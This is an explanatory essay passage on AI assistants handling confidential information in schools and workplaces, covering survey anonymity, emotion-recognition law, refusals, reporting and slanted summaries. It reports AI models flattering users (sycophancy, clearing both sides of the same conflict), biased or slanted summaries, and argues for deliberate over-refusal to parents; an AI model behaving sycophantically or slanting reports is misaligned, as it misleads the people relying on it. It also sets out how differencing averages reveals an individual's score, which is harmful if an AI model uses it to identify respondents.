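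The minimum for comments is based on the number of people who answered the survey, including those who wrote nothing. If the teacher was the only one of ten respondents to write a comment, the head could read it. Microsoft applies a stricter rule to Copilot's list of topics, leaving out any topic that too few commenters raised.

An employer can also change the rules after people have answered. If it lowers the general minimum, the new figure applies to closed surveys too, so the teacher might answer under a minimum of five and appear in results under a minimum of three. Employers can avoid this by setting a minimum for a particular survey, because they can't change that minimum once the survey is live. Microsoft better handles an employer's decision to make a survey identifiable, because the confidentiality statement that staff see changes automatically.

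If a head asks Copilot to summarise women's comments but doesn't have permission to filter by gender, Copilot summarises everyone's comments instead. This protects the women, but a head who doesn't check which filters Copilot applied may mistake the summary for the women's opinion.

### How an average reveals one person's answer

A minimum group size prevents a manager from looking up one person's score directly, but it offers much less protection when the manager can compare two results. Suppose five people rate their manager out of ten and average 6.0, for a total of 30. One of them leaves, and the other four, whose scores haven't changed, average 7.0, for a total of 28. So the person who left gave a 2. In general, if *n* people average *a*, and the *n* − 1 who remain average *b*, the missing score is *na* − (*n* − 1)*b*.

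The calculation assumes that the other four gave the same answers both times. If the surveys were a year apart, their answers may have changed, and the manager gets only an estimate. But the method also works within a single survey, without anyone leaving. A manager might look at the average for all five, then filter the results to people who joined more than a year ago. If that removes one recent recruit, the manager can calculate the recruit's exact score.

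Glint's default minimum of five would hide the four-person average and so protect the leaver in this example. A minimum of four would not. Nor does a higher minimum help once the groups are larger:

| Minimum group size | Before | After | Missing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 people × 6.0 = 30 | 4 people × 7.0 = 28 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 people × 6.0 = 36 | 5 people × 6.8 = 34 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 people × 6.0 = 66 | 10 people × 6.4 = 64 | 2 |

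In each row, both groups are large enough to display. The rule is applied to each result separately, but the manager learns the score from the difference between two results. Myndoor's minimum of ten had the same weakness, because an employer who gets weekly reports can compare many pairs of figures, though people's stress probably changes too much from week to week to give an exact answer.

If one team is too small to display, Microsoft's Glint may also hide another team's score, so that managers can't find the missing figure by "simple math". In Microsoft's example, one team has a single respondent, and under the default settings a team of 350 loses its score too. Otherwise, a manager who knew the overall average could subtract the other teams' scores and work out that one person's. An employer can weaken the rule, however, and in Microsoft's second example only the single respondent's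 score stays hidden. The rule also covers only teams within one report, so it would not by itself prevent a manager from comparing last year's report with this year's.

Sometimes an average reveals individual answers without any subtraction. If five people average 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 10, all of them answered 1. A member of that team can also remove their own answer from the average, which leaves the average of only the other four.

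Differential privacy offers better protection by adding random error to each published figure, so that the figure would look much the same whether or not any one person had taken part. Microsoft's Viva Insights, which reports on how teams spend their working time, combines this with a minimum group size of five. *How is personal privacy protected in Viva Insights?*, a page by the reseller Professional Advantage, claims that this makes it "impossible to infer any specific information about any individual". That overstates the protection, because differential privacy only limits how much each figure can reveal, and a manager who sees more figures can learn more.

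It also works badly for small teams. On a scale from 1 to 10, one person can shift the average of five people by up to 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 points. The random error has to be roughly that large to hide any one person's score, so a true average of 6.0 could easily appear as 4 or 8. With 500 people, an error of about 0.02 is enough. A school can publish a useful and fairly private figure for its whole district, but for a department of five it has to give up most of the usefulness or most of the privacy.

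### What US law protects

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to keep medical information from their own examinations, inquiries and voluntary health programmes in separate, confidential files. Supervisors may learn about necessary restrictions and accommodations, which is close to what an occupational physician reports. But the protection depends on how the employer obtained the information. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), a worker who had missed a day received an email asking what was going on, and he replied that he had severe migraines. A federal appeals court held that the email was not a medical inquiry, so the employer had no duty under the Act to keep his answer confidential.

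The same could happen to Maya's teacher, who might mention the panic attacks to a general HR assistant while explaining an absence. The teacher would have a better claim to confidentiality if they told a wellbeing programme instead, even if the same model ran both.

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. It covers a complaint made on behalf of several colleagues, but usually not one person's private grievance. An employer can break the law by spying on such activity or by giving staff the impression that it is spying. A manager who asks an AI assistant to list everyone who has criticised the timetable comes uncomfortably close to spying. The Act does not cover public school teachers, who depend on state law.

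### The bans on reading employees' emotions

In the EU, employers need a legal basis to process staff data, and health data gets extra protection. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, including during recruitment and school admissions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Actu Alt Plus' *IA et émotions au travail* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum attributes it mainly to the imbalance of power at work and in education.

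The Act makes an exception for uses "intended for medical or safety reasons" (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission interprets this narrowly in its guidelines. Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that an employer could not use the exception to look for burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing fraud does not qualify. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions, so an airline may use software that detects fatigue in pilots.

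The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and exclude written text. On this reading, the ban stops an employer from using AI to detect anger in the teacher's voice but not in the teacher's emails. A European version of Maya's tutor could likewise label her frustrated from what she typed but not from how she sounded. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but also detects emotions.

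Yet the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali cited the ban in its reasoning about Myndoor, which reads only text, though the formal warning lists only breaches of data protection law. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, and the guidelines don't bind courts, so an employer would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading. Enforcement of the ban is still at an early stage. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that Denmark had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices.

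California has passed a similar law, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1883* (2026), which the governor approved on 30 September and which applies from January 2027. With some exceptions, it forbids public and private employers to use AI surveillance tools that infer a person's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) lists tools that collect employees' communications among these surveillance tools, so the law may well cover software that reads text. The penalty is only $500 per violation, and California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the Senate removed employees' right to sue.

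An earlier draft of the law would also have barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer who was engaging in legally protected activity, such as organising a joint complaint, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Barnes & Thornburg describe the final law as targeting only emotion recognition and neural data. This law will therefore stop a California school from asking an AI whether the teacher is angry with the head of department, but not from asking which teachers are planning to complain about the head together.

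## What withholding reveals, and what reporting deters

A head of department who asks an AI assistant which teachers are planning to complain may learn something even from a refusal. If the assistant normally answers "nobody" when no teacher is planning to, a refusal suggests that somebody is. In the same way, Maya's parent could learn that she has confided something to her tutor, even if the tutor never repeats it. Passing on what she confides creates a different problem, because students who expect a report will confide less.

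### Why silence looks like bad news

Economists worked out what silence reveals by studying sellers who know more than their customers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines someone selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number inside but may say as little as they like. If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. The buyer also concludes that a box without a label is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well print the exact number.

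Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each fact about a product. Buyers who can tell that he is withholding something assume it is very unfavourable, so he discloses everything. In the process economists call unravelling, the best sellers disclose to distinguish themselves, which gives the next best a reason to disclose too, until only the worst stay silent.

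Reports on students could unravel too. Suppose the tutor tells parents when their child seems happy and says nothing about mood otherwise. For three weeks, Maya's parent reads that she is cheerful, and in the fourth week reads only about algebra. The parent would reasonably wonder what had changed.

Dranove and Jin's survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, and real markets often violate them. Several are doubtful for a school too. One is that readers notice when something is missing. A parent who gets one paragraph about weeks of chat expects the AI to leave out nearly everything, so they are unlikely to notice a particular omission. A parent who asks a direct question and gets a refusal will almost certainly notice. An omission from a summary therefore usually reveals less than a refusal does.

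The sender must also have the information. *Certification Design with Common Values* explains Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers don't know the quality of their own goods, sellers of bad goods can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Many students talk to a tutor only about algebra, so a report that doesn't mention home may just mean that the subject never came up. This protects Maya less as more of her classmates confide in the tutor, because the omission is then less likely to have that explanation.

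Many readers don't draw the sceptical conclusion anyway. In a simple game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, but many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients stubbornly believe their own doctors and hospitals are above average, which may be one reason hospitals can keep quiet about their ratings. Parents may be just as trusting about their own children. That would help Maya keep her secret, but only because her parent wrongly took silence for good news. A parent who gets a weekly report also gets plenty of feedback.

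### How much a refusal gives away

Suppose that 10 in every 100 students have told an AI tutor something sensitive about home, and all 100 parents ask whether their child has done so. The tutor refuses to answer the parents of those 10 students, and also refuses 20% of the other 90 parents, which is 18 more. Of the 28 parents who are refused, 10 have a child who disclosed something, so a refusal raises the probability of a disclosure from 10% to 10/28, or about 36%. The 72 parents who get an answer learn that their child has disclosed nothing sensitive about home.

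In general, let *p* be the share of students with a secret, *r₁* the refusal rate when there is a secret, and *r₀* the refusal rate when there isn't. After a refusal, the probability of a secret is

*p r₁* / (*p r₁* + (1 − *p*) *r₀*).

This equals *p* only if the two refusal rates are the same. An AI that never reveals a secret and never lies has to refuse whenever there is one, so *r₁* is 1. To give nothing away, it must also refuse whenever there is no secret, so *r₀* must be 1 too. All 100 parents who ask that question then get a refusal, there is a secret in 10 of those cases, and the estimate stays at 10%.

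Parents can also uncover a secret within a week by repeatedly asking an AI that seems only slightly inconsistent. If the needless refusals occur at random each time, a parent who asks twice and is refused both times should put the chance of a secret at 74%, because fewer than 4 of the 90 innocent cases would produce two refusals in a row. After three refusals, the estimate rises to 93%.

Refusals must not depend on the secret, so the AI should decide whether to refuse based on the question and who is asking, without consulting the log. Someone who knows the school's policy but has never seen Maya's log should be able to predict the answer. The wording must also be the same, since parents will compare a brisk refusal with a sympathetic one.

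*Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a paper on databases, warns that a system using only non-sensitive data may still reveal sensitive data connected with it, and therefore adopts a stricter standard called full deniability. A tutor that refuses to discuss a student's home life but volunteers that the student was online at three in the morning would not meet that standard.

US government agencies have followed the same rule for decades when they reply that they can neither confirm nor deny that a record exists. Officials call these "Glomar" responses after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, because the CIA refused to discuss its ties to the ship. According to the Office of Government Information Services (2024), personal privacy is now one of the two subjects that most often prompt them. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) explains why agencies must be consistent. If an agency tells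 nine people that it has no investigative records on the person they asked about, then refuses to confirm or deny the tenth time, it reveals that the tenth person has a record. The FBI says in a letter quoted in *Greenspan vs USA* (2025) that its standard reply "should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist."

The same guidance lets the person concerned waive the protection in writing. That seems fair when a stranger is asking, but it could defeat the rule within a family. Maya's parent could ask her to sign, and a student with nothing to hide would probably agree, so a refusal would look like a sign that she was hiding something. A school could reduce this pressure by letting students send individual messages home without offering a general waiver.

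In the example, refusing everyone denies 72 parents a true and reassuring answer so that 10 students can keep a secret. This is deliberate over-refusal, and a parent could fairly object that the school is hiding good news from most families. The Department of Justice has recognised this problem too. It considers the Glomar response impracticable for some especially sensitive records because agencies would have to use it for so many requests that it would greatly limit public access.

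A school can reduce the drawbacks of refusing by keeping the refusal narrow. It might withhold what students say about home and staff but still answer parents fully about grades and missed work. The school also needn't hide everything about a sensitive record. Training slides from the Department of Justice distinguish refusals that protect the existence of records from refusals that protect only their contents. The school can admit that Maya has a chat log if every student has one, but if only troubled students have counselling files, admitting that she has one would reveal that she is troubled.

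### Withholding, vagueness, half-truths and lies

Grossman also distinguishes withholding from lying. A dealer whose diamond weighs one ounce may say nothing or say that it weighs at least half an ounce, and both count as truthful, but saying that it weighs two ounces would be a lie. This distinction is enough for Grossman because buyers in the model are never fooled by what a seller leaves out. Real parents can be fooled, so a school also has to worry about statements that are true but misleading.

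Suppose Maya's parent asks the tutor whether anything is bothering her.

| Kind of reply | Example | What the parent may believe |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | "I don't tell parents about students' worries, whoever the student is." | There may or may not be something |
| Vague | "She might need extra time for her work." | Something is affecting her work |
| Misleading half-truth | "Her algebra is going really well." | Nothing is wrong |
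| Lie | "No, nothing." | Nothing is wrong |

Only the last reply is false, but the half-truth does nearly as much damage. A parent who gets either will probably stop asking, whereas a parent who gets an open refusal knows to ask Maya. The same remark about algebra would be harmless in a weekly report on schoolwork, where it wouldn't answer a question about Maya's worries.

Vague replies are honest but reveal more than they seem to. If the tutor suggests extra time only for students with trouble at home, the teacher can infer the trouble from the suggestion. The suggestion protects Maya's privacy only if the tutor also makes it for students dealing with flu, funerals or broken laptops, and the teacher can't tell which reason applies.

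The lie avoids the suspicion that a refusal can cause, and one could defend it as what a tactful friend would say, but its advantage depends on parents not knowing the policy. Once they learn that the tutor says "nothing" about every child, the answer tells them no more than a universal refusal would, and their estimate returns to 10%. They would also have good reason to doubt the tutor when it tells them something true about algebra.

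### What teenagers stop saying

The best evidence on the chilling effect, in which people say less because they expect someone to report what they say, comes from medicine. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) reports a randomised trial with 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student listened to a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

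When the doctor made either promise, 46.5% of students were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor said nothing. The promises had a larger effect on students' stated willingness to return, which rose from 53% without a promise to 62% with the conditional promise and 72% with the complete one. So the promise with exceptions raised willingness to return by about half as much as the complete promise.

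These students were saying what they would tell a fictional doctor, and real patients may behave differently. Even when promised confidentiality, more than half would not have disclosed something sensitive. The trial also did not test a doctor who announced that a report would go to the parents. That would be the closest comparison to a tutor that reports home, and it would presumably deter students more than a doctor who says nothing about confidentiality.

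Fear that their parents will find out can keep teenagers from seeking health care. In *Confidentiality in health care*, a 1993 survey of 1,295 high school students, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% said they would forgo care in some situations if their parents might find out. Of those with a regular source of care, 86% would see their usual doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would do so about pregnancy, AIDS or substance abuse that they wanted to keep private. 68% had concerns about privacy at a school health centre, so students may have similar concerns about a tutor that belongs to the school.

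There is much less evidence about chatbots. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students do tasks such as drafting emails and summarising text with a simulated ChatGPT. The materials contained names, addresses and other personal details. In the first session, the students concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. In a later session, a panel with options to remove, disguise or generalise such details appeared when the students tried to send them. The students then thought more about what to protect, and sometimes edited details by hand.

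The students were handling invented data, and nobody was going to report them to a parent. But the result suggests that people may confide freely in a monitored chatbot simply because they aren't thinking about who will read what they write. So if students confide as much as before when a school starts monitoring, the school can't conclude that they don't mind. It might even be tempted to keep its privacy notice inconspicuous, since a clear one could reduce what staff learn. That would exploit a student's false belief much as telling a parent a half-truth exploits theirs, and it would probably stop working once a few students' remarks had reached home. This is consistent with surveys of school monitoring, in which students reported writing more guardedly when they knew about it.

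### When confidentiality helps more students than reporting

Whether reporting does more good than harm depends on how many students it silences and how much it helps the others. Suppose 100 students have troubles at home. If the tutor keeps what they say private, 60 confide and half of those get useful help, so 30 benefit. If the tutor tells their parents, only 30 confide, but 80% of those get useful help because an adult can now act, so 24 benefit.

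With *c* for the number who confide and *h* for the share of them who get help, reporting helps more students when

*c* (reported) × *h* (reported) > *c* (private) × *h* (private).

At these rates of help, reporting helps more students only if more than 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of the 60 students who would have confided privately still confide, which means at least 38 of them. All these numbers are assumptions, not estimates. The calculation also treats all help as equally valuable, ignores students whose parents punish them for what they said, and assumes that students who don't tell the tutor tell nobody.

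The least certain figure is the half who get help privately. A counsellor might help that many, but an algebra tutor that only listens sympathetically might help far fewer. If it helps only 20%, 12 students benefit from privacy and 24 from reporting. A school that promises confidentiality therefore needs to offer students further help, or the parents have the stronger argument.

Parents have an even better case when the danger is high. If the 100 students were suicidal, a private chat might help only one in ten of those who confided. Privacy would then help 6 students and reporting 24, even though reporting halved the number who confided. Unlike a chatbot, a parent can remove pills from the house or take a child to hospital.

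Reporting may also deter some teenagers less than others. *Earning trust and losing it*, an article for doctors, advises them to expect adolescents with chronic illnesses to be more comfortable involving their parents than healthy adolescents are. No single reporting rule will suit both groups.

### Exceptions for danger

The usual compromise is to promise confidentiality except when somebody is in serious danger. The exception can deter any student who hears about it, but it helps only those in serious danger. Suppose that 10 of the 100 troubled students are in serious danger, and that the exception reduces confiding by about a seventh, which is how much the conditional promise reduced willingness to return in the trial by Ford and colleagues. The number who confide then falls from 60 to about 52. With the same rates of help as before, roughly four fewer students get help with ordinary troubles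 and roughly four more of those in serious danger get help, an exchange most people would accept.

Somebody then has to decide how strong the signs of danger must be before the software flags a student. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 students, 10 are in serious danger. A sensitive setting catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other students. A strict setting catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%.

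| Setting | In danger and flagged | In danger and missed | Flagged by mistake | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |
| Strict | 7 | 3 | 10 | 41% |

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms here, because 99% of the students are not in danger. If only one student in 1,000 were in danger, fewer than 2% of the sensitive setting's alerts would be correct.

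The sensitive setting finds two more students in danger but raises 40 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice if finding one such student matters more than avoiding 20 false alarms. Many parents would gladly accept that trade when the risk is suicide. But besides embarrassing a family, a false alarm can make other students in danger harder to find. A student whose dark joke is reported to her parents may warn her friends, and a friend in danger may then stop writing about it where the software would detect it.

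If alerts go to a counsellor first, the school can use the sensitive setting and require much stronger evidence before telling parents. The counsellor would then have 59 conversations, most of them unnecessary. An urgent case can't wait for an appointment, and if the danger comes from a parent, the alert must go to somebody else.

The school has to read the log to look for danger, but its refusals to parents must not depend on what the log contains. It can meet both requirements by using two programs. One checks every chat for signs of danger, and the other answers parents' questions about home without seeing the chats. Maya's log would trigger no alert, and her parent would get the same refusal as any other parent.

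That refusal can still give the parent some honest reassurance. Under the sensitive setting, a parent who has received no alert can lower their estimate of serious danger from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940, if every alert about their child would reach them. If counsellors screen the alerts first, the reassurance also depends on the counsellors' judgement. And if the software catches only one in ten students in serious danger, the estimate falls only to about 1 in 105. Parents who rely on the absence of alerts therefore need to know how often the software misses a child in danger.

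## How the wording of a summary favours one party

A school can keep the quarrels and the fear out of its reports and still mislead people about Maya, because a summary can take a side even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the log shows that she now gets eight algebra problems in ten right, up from five in September. She has missed three of this term's 20 assignments, all in the past two weeks, and the school accepts late work until Friday. An AI might write these three summaries:

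| Reader | Summary |
|---|---|
| Parent | "Maya's algebra is going really well. She now gets eight problems in ten right, and she has a few assignments to catch up on." |
| Teacher | "Maya failed to hand in three assignments in two weeks and has given no reason. She is capable of the work, since she now gets eight algebra problems in ten right." |
| Maya | "You've gone from five algebra problems in ten to eight, which is a big step. You've also handed in 17 of this term's 20 assignments." |

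The parent will probably conclude that Maya is doing well, and the teacher will probably think that she could do the work but isn't bothering. Maya may not realise that she has only until Friday to hand in the missing work.

### How the three versions differ

The parent's summary opens with the algebra and the teacher's with the missed work, and readers tend to take whatever comes first as the main point. The order also affects how they interpret the second fact, so good algebra mentioned after the missed work looks like evidence that Maya could have done that work.

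Much of the emphasis comes from how the AI counts. "Three assignments in two weeks" sounds like a collapse and "17 of 20" like a decent term, though both describe the same record. Each version also leaves out useful context. The teacher doesn't learn that Maya had handed in everything until two weeks ago, which might suggest that something had changed. Maya's version is the most flattering to her, but it may also serve her worst because it omits the deadline.

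The most unfair phrase is "has given no reason". It is true, because Maya never told the tutor why she missed the work, but it implies that somebody asked her. It also makes her look evasive, when the log contains two possible reasons that the school is keeping private for her sake. An AI that isn't allowed to discuss a student's reasons also shouldn't mention that she gave none.

If the AI did offer a cause, it would have to choose how sure to sound. "Maya may be losing interest" and "Maya has lost interest" would rest on the same guess. Calling her "disengaged" turns that guess into a description of her. Maya can check whether she missed three assignments, and can fix that by handing them in. "Disengaged" is much harder to disprove because it could describe a student who is bored, ill or frightened. Labels like this can affect how professionals treat people. *Detecting stigmatizing language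 in clinical notes with large language models* cites evidence that the term "substance abuser" provokes more negative attitudes in health workers than "substance use disorder" does.

The AI must also decide whose account to report as fact. Suppose Maya had told the tutor that she uploaded one of the three assignments. "Maya missed three assignments" would treat the gradebook as correct, and "Maya claims she uploaded one" would cast doubt on what she said. If the summary said "The gradebook shows three missing, and Maya says she uploaded one", the teacher could check whether the upload exists.

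### Adapting a summary without distorting it

Reports can still differ by reader. The teacher may want to know which equations Maya keeps getting wrong, the parent may need the same information in plainer language, and Maya needs the deadline. Two questions help to distinguish this kind of adaptation from distortion. Would Maya recognise the report as a fair description of her work? Could the beliefs that two readers form from their reports both be true?

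Maya would probably object to the teacher's summary. It also leaves the teacher thinking she has stopped trying, while the parent thinks she is keeping up. The school could avoid this conflict by giving both of them the algebra and assignment figures, then telling the teacher about Maya's mistakes with negative signs and the parent about Friday.

The two questions can't replace a check against the log. Maya might reject an accurate account because it is unwelcome, or accept a flattering but inaccurate one. If two adults both read that she is lazy, their beliefs would be compatible but could still be wrong. Confidentiality also makes the comparison harder, because the adults will know different things even if the AI treats them fairly. Their summaries can differ, as long as neither supports a conclusion that the other would contradict.

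### Where the tilt comes from

The school's own instructions are an obvious source of slant. A school that tells its AI to keep messages home positive will get something like the parent's summary, and one that tells it to look for students who are falling behind will get something like the teacher's.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested how assigning a role to a model affects its summaries of 200 Swiss Supreme Court rulings. They had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise each ruling four times, once with no role and three times from the position of a judge or of a lawyer on one side. Summaries for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes included fewer of the ruling's facts than those for judges or for no role, although the defence summaries were longer on average. People with Swiss legal training rated summaries of ten cases.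 In the five criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with under 20% of its prosecution summaries.

The defence result is unsurprising, because the model had instructions to find arguments for the client and rebut the other side. It shows how much a deployer can change the output by naming a role. Companies have since replaced both models, but a current model that follows instructions better might well favour one side more strongly when told to.

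The recipient's request can also bias a summary. "Why has Maya stopped trying?" assumes that she has, unlike "How is Maya doing?" In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a mistaken opinion more often when the user wrote "I believe" than when the user attributed it to other people. The user's claimed expertise made little difference. A teacher who writes "I think Maya has stopped trying" might get more agreement than one who reports that colleagues think so, though the experiments did not involve reports on students.

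Models also tend to please whoever is asking, which is called sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's choices between possible answers, and people like to hear that they are right. *PARROT* (2025) describes an analysis of about 15,000 such comparisons, which estimated that matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be chosen. Conversation history may make sycophancy worse. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes simple agreement from "perspective sycophancy", in which a model excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint. An assistant that has read a teacher's complaints about a class all term could mirror the teacher's view even when the teacher asks a neutral question.

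The clearest recent evidence comes from giving models both sides of the same conflict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each conflict had two versions, one by the person whom Reddit users had cleared and one from the viewpoint of the person at fault. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother's version describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. Four models judged the versions in separate conversations and could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault. The table shows how often they cleared both people.

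| Model | Through the developers' interface | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

In some of these conflicts, neither party may have been in the wrong, so telling both that they were right was not always a mistake. The companies have also released newer models since the tests in spring 2026. Still, the models told a large share of opposing pairs that both were in the right. If Maya and her parent each asked such a model about the missed work, both might feel vindicated. Because the results differ between the columns, a school also can't assume that its tutor will behave like the consumer app built on the same model.

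A summary can also favour one party because people with biases wrote much of the text the model was trained on. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) reviews research showing that teachers, especially White teachers, often give minority students too much praise and too little useful criticism. Teachers also tend to expect less of students with learning disabilities and students still learning English. A model that learned these habits could write a kind and accurate report that never mentions what the student needs to improve.

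### The same care records with the gender changed

Readers can't easily tell from a single summary whether a model has treated someone unfairly, because they can't see what it would have written about somebody else. To solve this problem, Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 records of older people's care needs from a London local authority, made male and female versions of each that differed only in gender, and had four models summarise both. Any consistent difference between the summaries would then come from the model.

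Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences in topics or wording between men and women. Google's Gemma did, and it generally described men's health problems more directly. It used the word "unable" 373 times about men and 276 times about women, and "complex" 167 times about men and 105 times about women. From one record, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. For a woman with the same record, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A care manager who read only these summaries might well visit the man first.

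Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health in its summaries of men than in its summaries of women, a modest overall difference that came mainly from omission. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for medical terms missing from the original records and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "health complications", which is accurate but gives a care manager almost no information.

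Both main models date from 2024 and their makers have replaced them, so the results don't show that a current model would do the same. The difference between the two models is more lasting evidence, because it suggests that this bias is avoidable. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* reasonably concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. A school choosing an AI tutor makes a similar decision about its students, whether or not it tests for this bias.

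### How often summaries change the tone

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews with the originals. Another model classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the classification changed in about 22% of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral. Reversals between positive and negative occurred at a rate of no more than about 2% in either direction for any model. About 6% of summaries followed the beginning of the source noticeably more closely than the middle.

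In the published version of the study, which tested a somewhat different set of models, the rate of change was 26.5%. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes how the study also measured the effect on readers. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, so the result shows how much a slanted summary can influence readers rather than the effect of a typical one. The models included GPT-3.5 and several small ones that newer models have since replaced.

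In *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), Pastorino and Moosavi looked for slant that a count of positive and negative words could miss. They examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems had produced from BBC articles. One article was about a study of mislabelled meat in South Africa. The human-written summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat had been sold as burgers and sausages, while an AI summary said the country had been "hit by a growing scandal". Both may be accurate, but the word "scandal" also prompts readers to disapprove.

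Pastorino and Moosavi estimated that human writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories in this way. The more capable models often exceeded both rates. The estimates depend on a panel of AI judges, whose ratings the researchers corrected using experts' ratings of 320 summaries. The tested systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are also old. But anyone summarising a story in one sentence has to choose an angle, so even a much better model couldn't avoid framing altogether.

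Quan and Shen found in *Soft Deception by Design* that AI summaries of TripAdvisor reviews were on average more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for weaker hotels and those with few reviews. Holtz, in *Information Disclosure and AI*, calls the result striking but asks whether it would hold if sentiment were measured in other ways. If school reports followed the same pattern, they would give the most misleading reassurance to the parents of struggling students.

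### Why human review may not remove the slant

Clinicians who assess AI summaries usually worry more about other faults than about slanted wording. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments and reported missing or confusing information more often than made-up information. One summary changed "moderate" heart valve disease to "severe", which could lead to the wrong treatment. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians considered bias rare in both kinds of summary, and rated the AI's better at avoiding important omissions. This is evidence against assuming that every AI summary is slanted, but a clinician reading about one patient couldn't have noticed the kind of difference Rickman found by comparing pairs of summaries.

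Reviewers can also add their own slant. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed. They searched both for 251 terms that can stigmatise patients. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the signed ones. Clinicians removed a term from 3,307 sections but added a new one to 5,453.

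Those percentages probably overstate the problem, because the list includes "control" and "failure", which are often ordinary medical words. Some edits may also have corrected the record, since a patient may really have declined a treatment. But clinicians added "apparently" 853 times, and sometimes "unreliable" or "poor historian", which cast doubt on what the patient said. A teacher annoyed with Maya could add similar words to an AI's draft.

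Slanted wording can also affect later decisions. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* notes that staff can copy stigmatising terms into new records, where other clinicians read them. These terms may also influence AI systems. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models invented patient notes that presented the same medical facts in neutral or stigmatising language. For example, the neutral version said a man "still has 10/10 pain", while the stigmatising version said he "is insisting" on it. The stigmatising versions generally led the models to recommend less intensive care, and a single sentence was enough to affect decisions. The nine included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which now have newer successors. A school that used one AI to write reports and another to decide from them who gets extra help could run into the same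 problem.

### What people infer from an AI-written message

Readers also draw conclusions from learning that an AI wrote a message. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. One teacher expected parents who discovered AI-written messages to conclude that the school didn't care about their child. Another thought students would dismiss AI-assisted feedback as all the machine's work and see no use in it. A third said they would always tell students when they had used AI, and that students could recognise AI text anyway.

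The student was less bothered by AI wording than by a teacher who hadn't read the work. The student accepted AI-written feedback if it contained the teacher's own judgement, but not if the teacher had pasted it in unread. Farooq and colleagues therefore suggest that teachers explain what they checked and changed, which tells a reader more than just saying they used AI.

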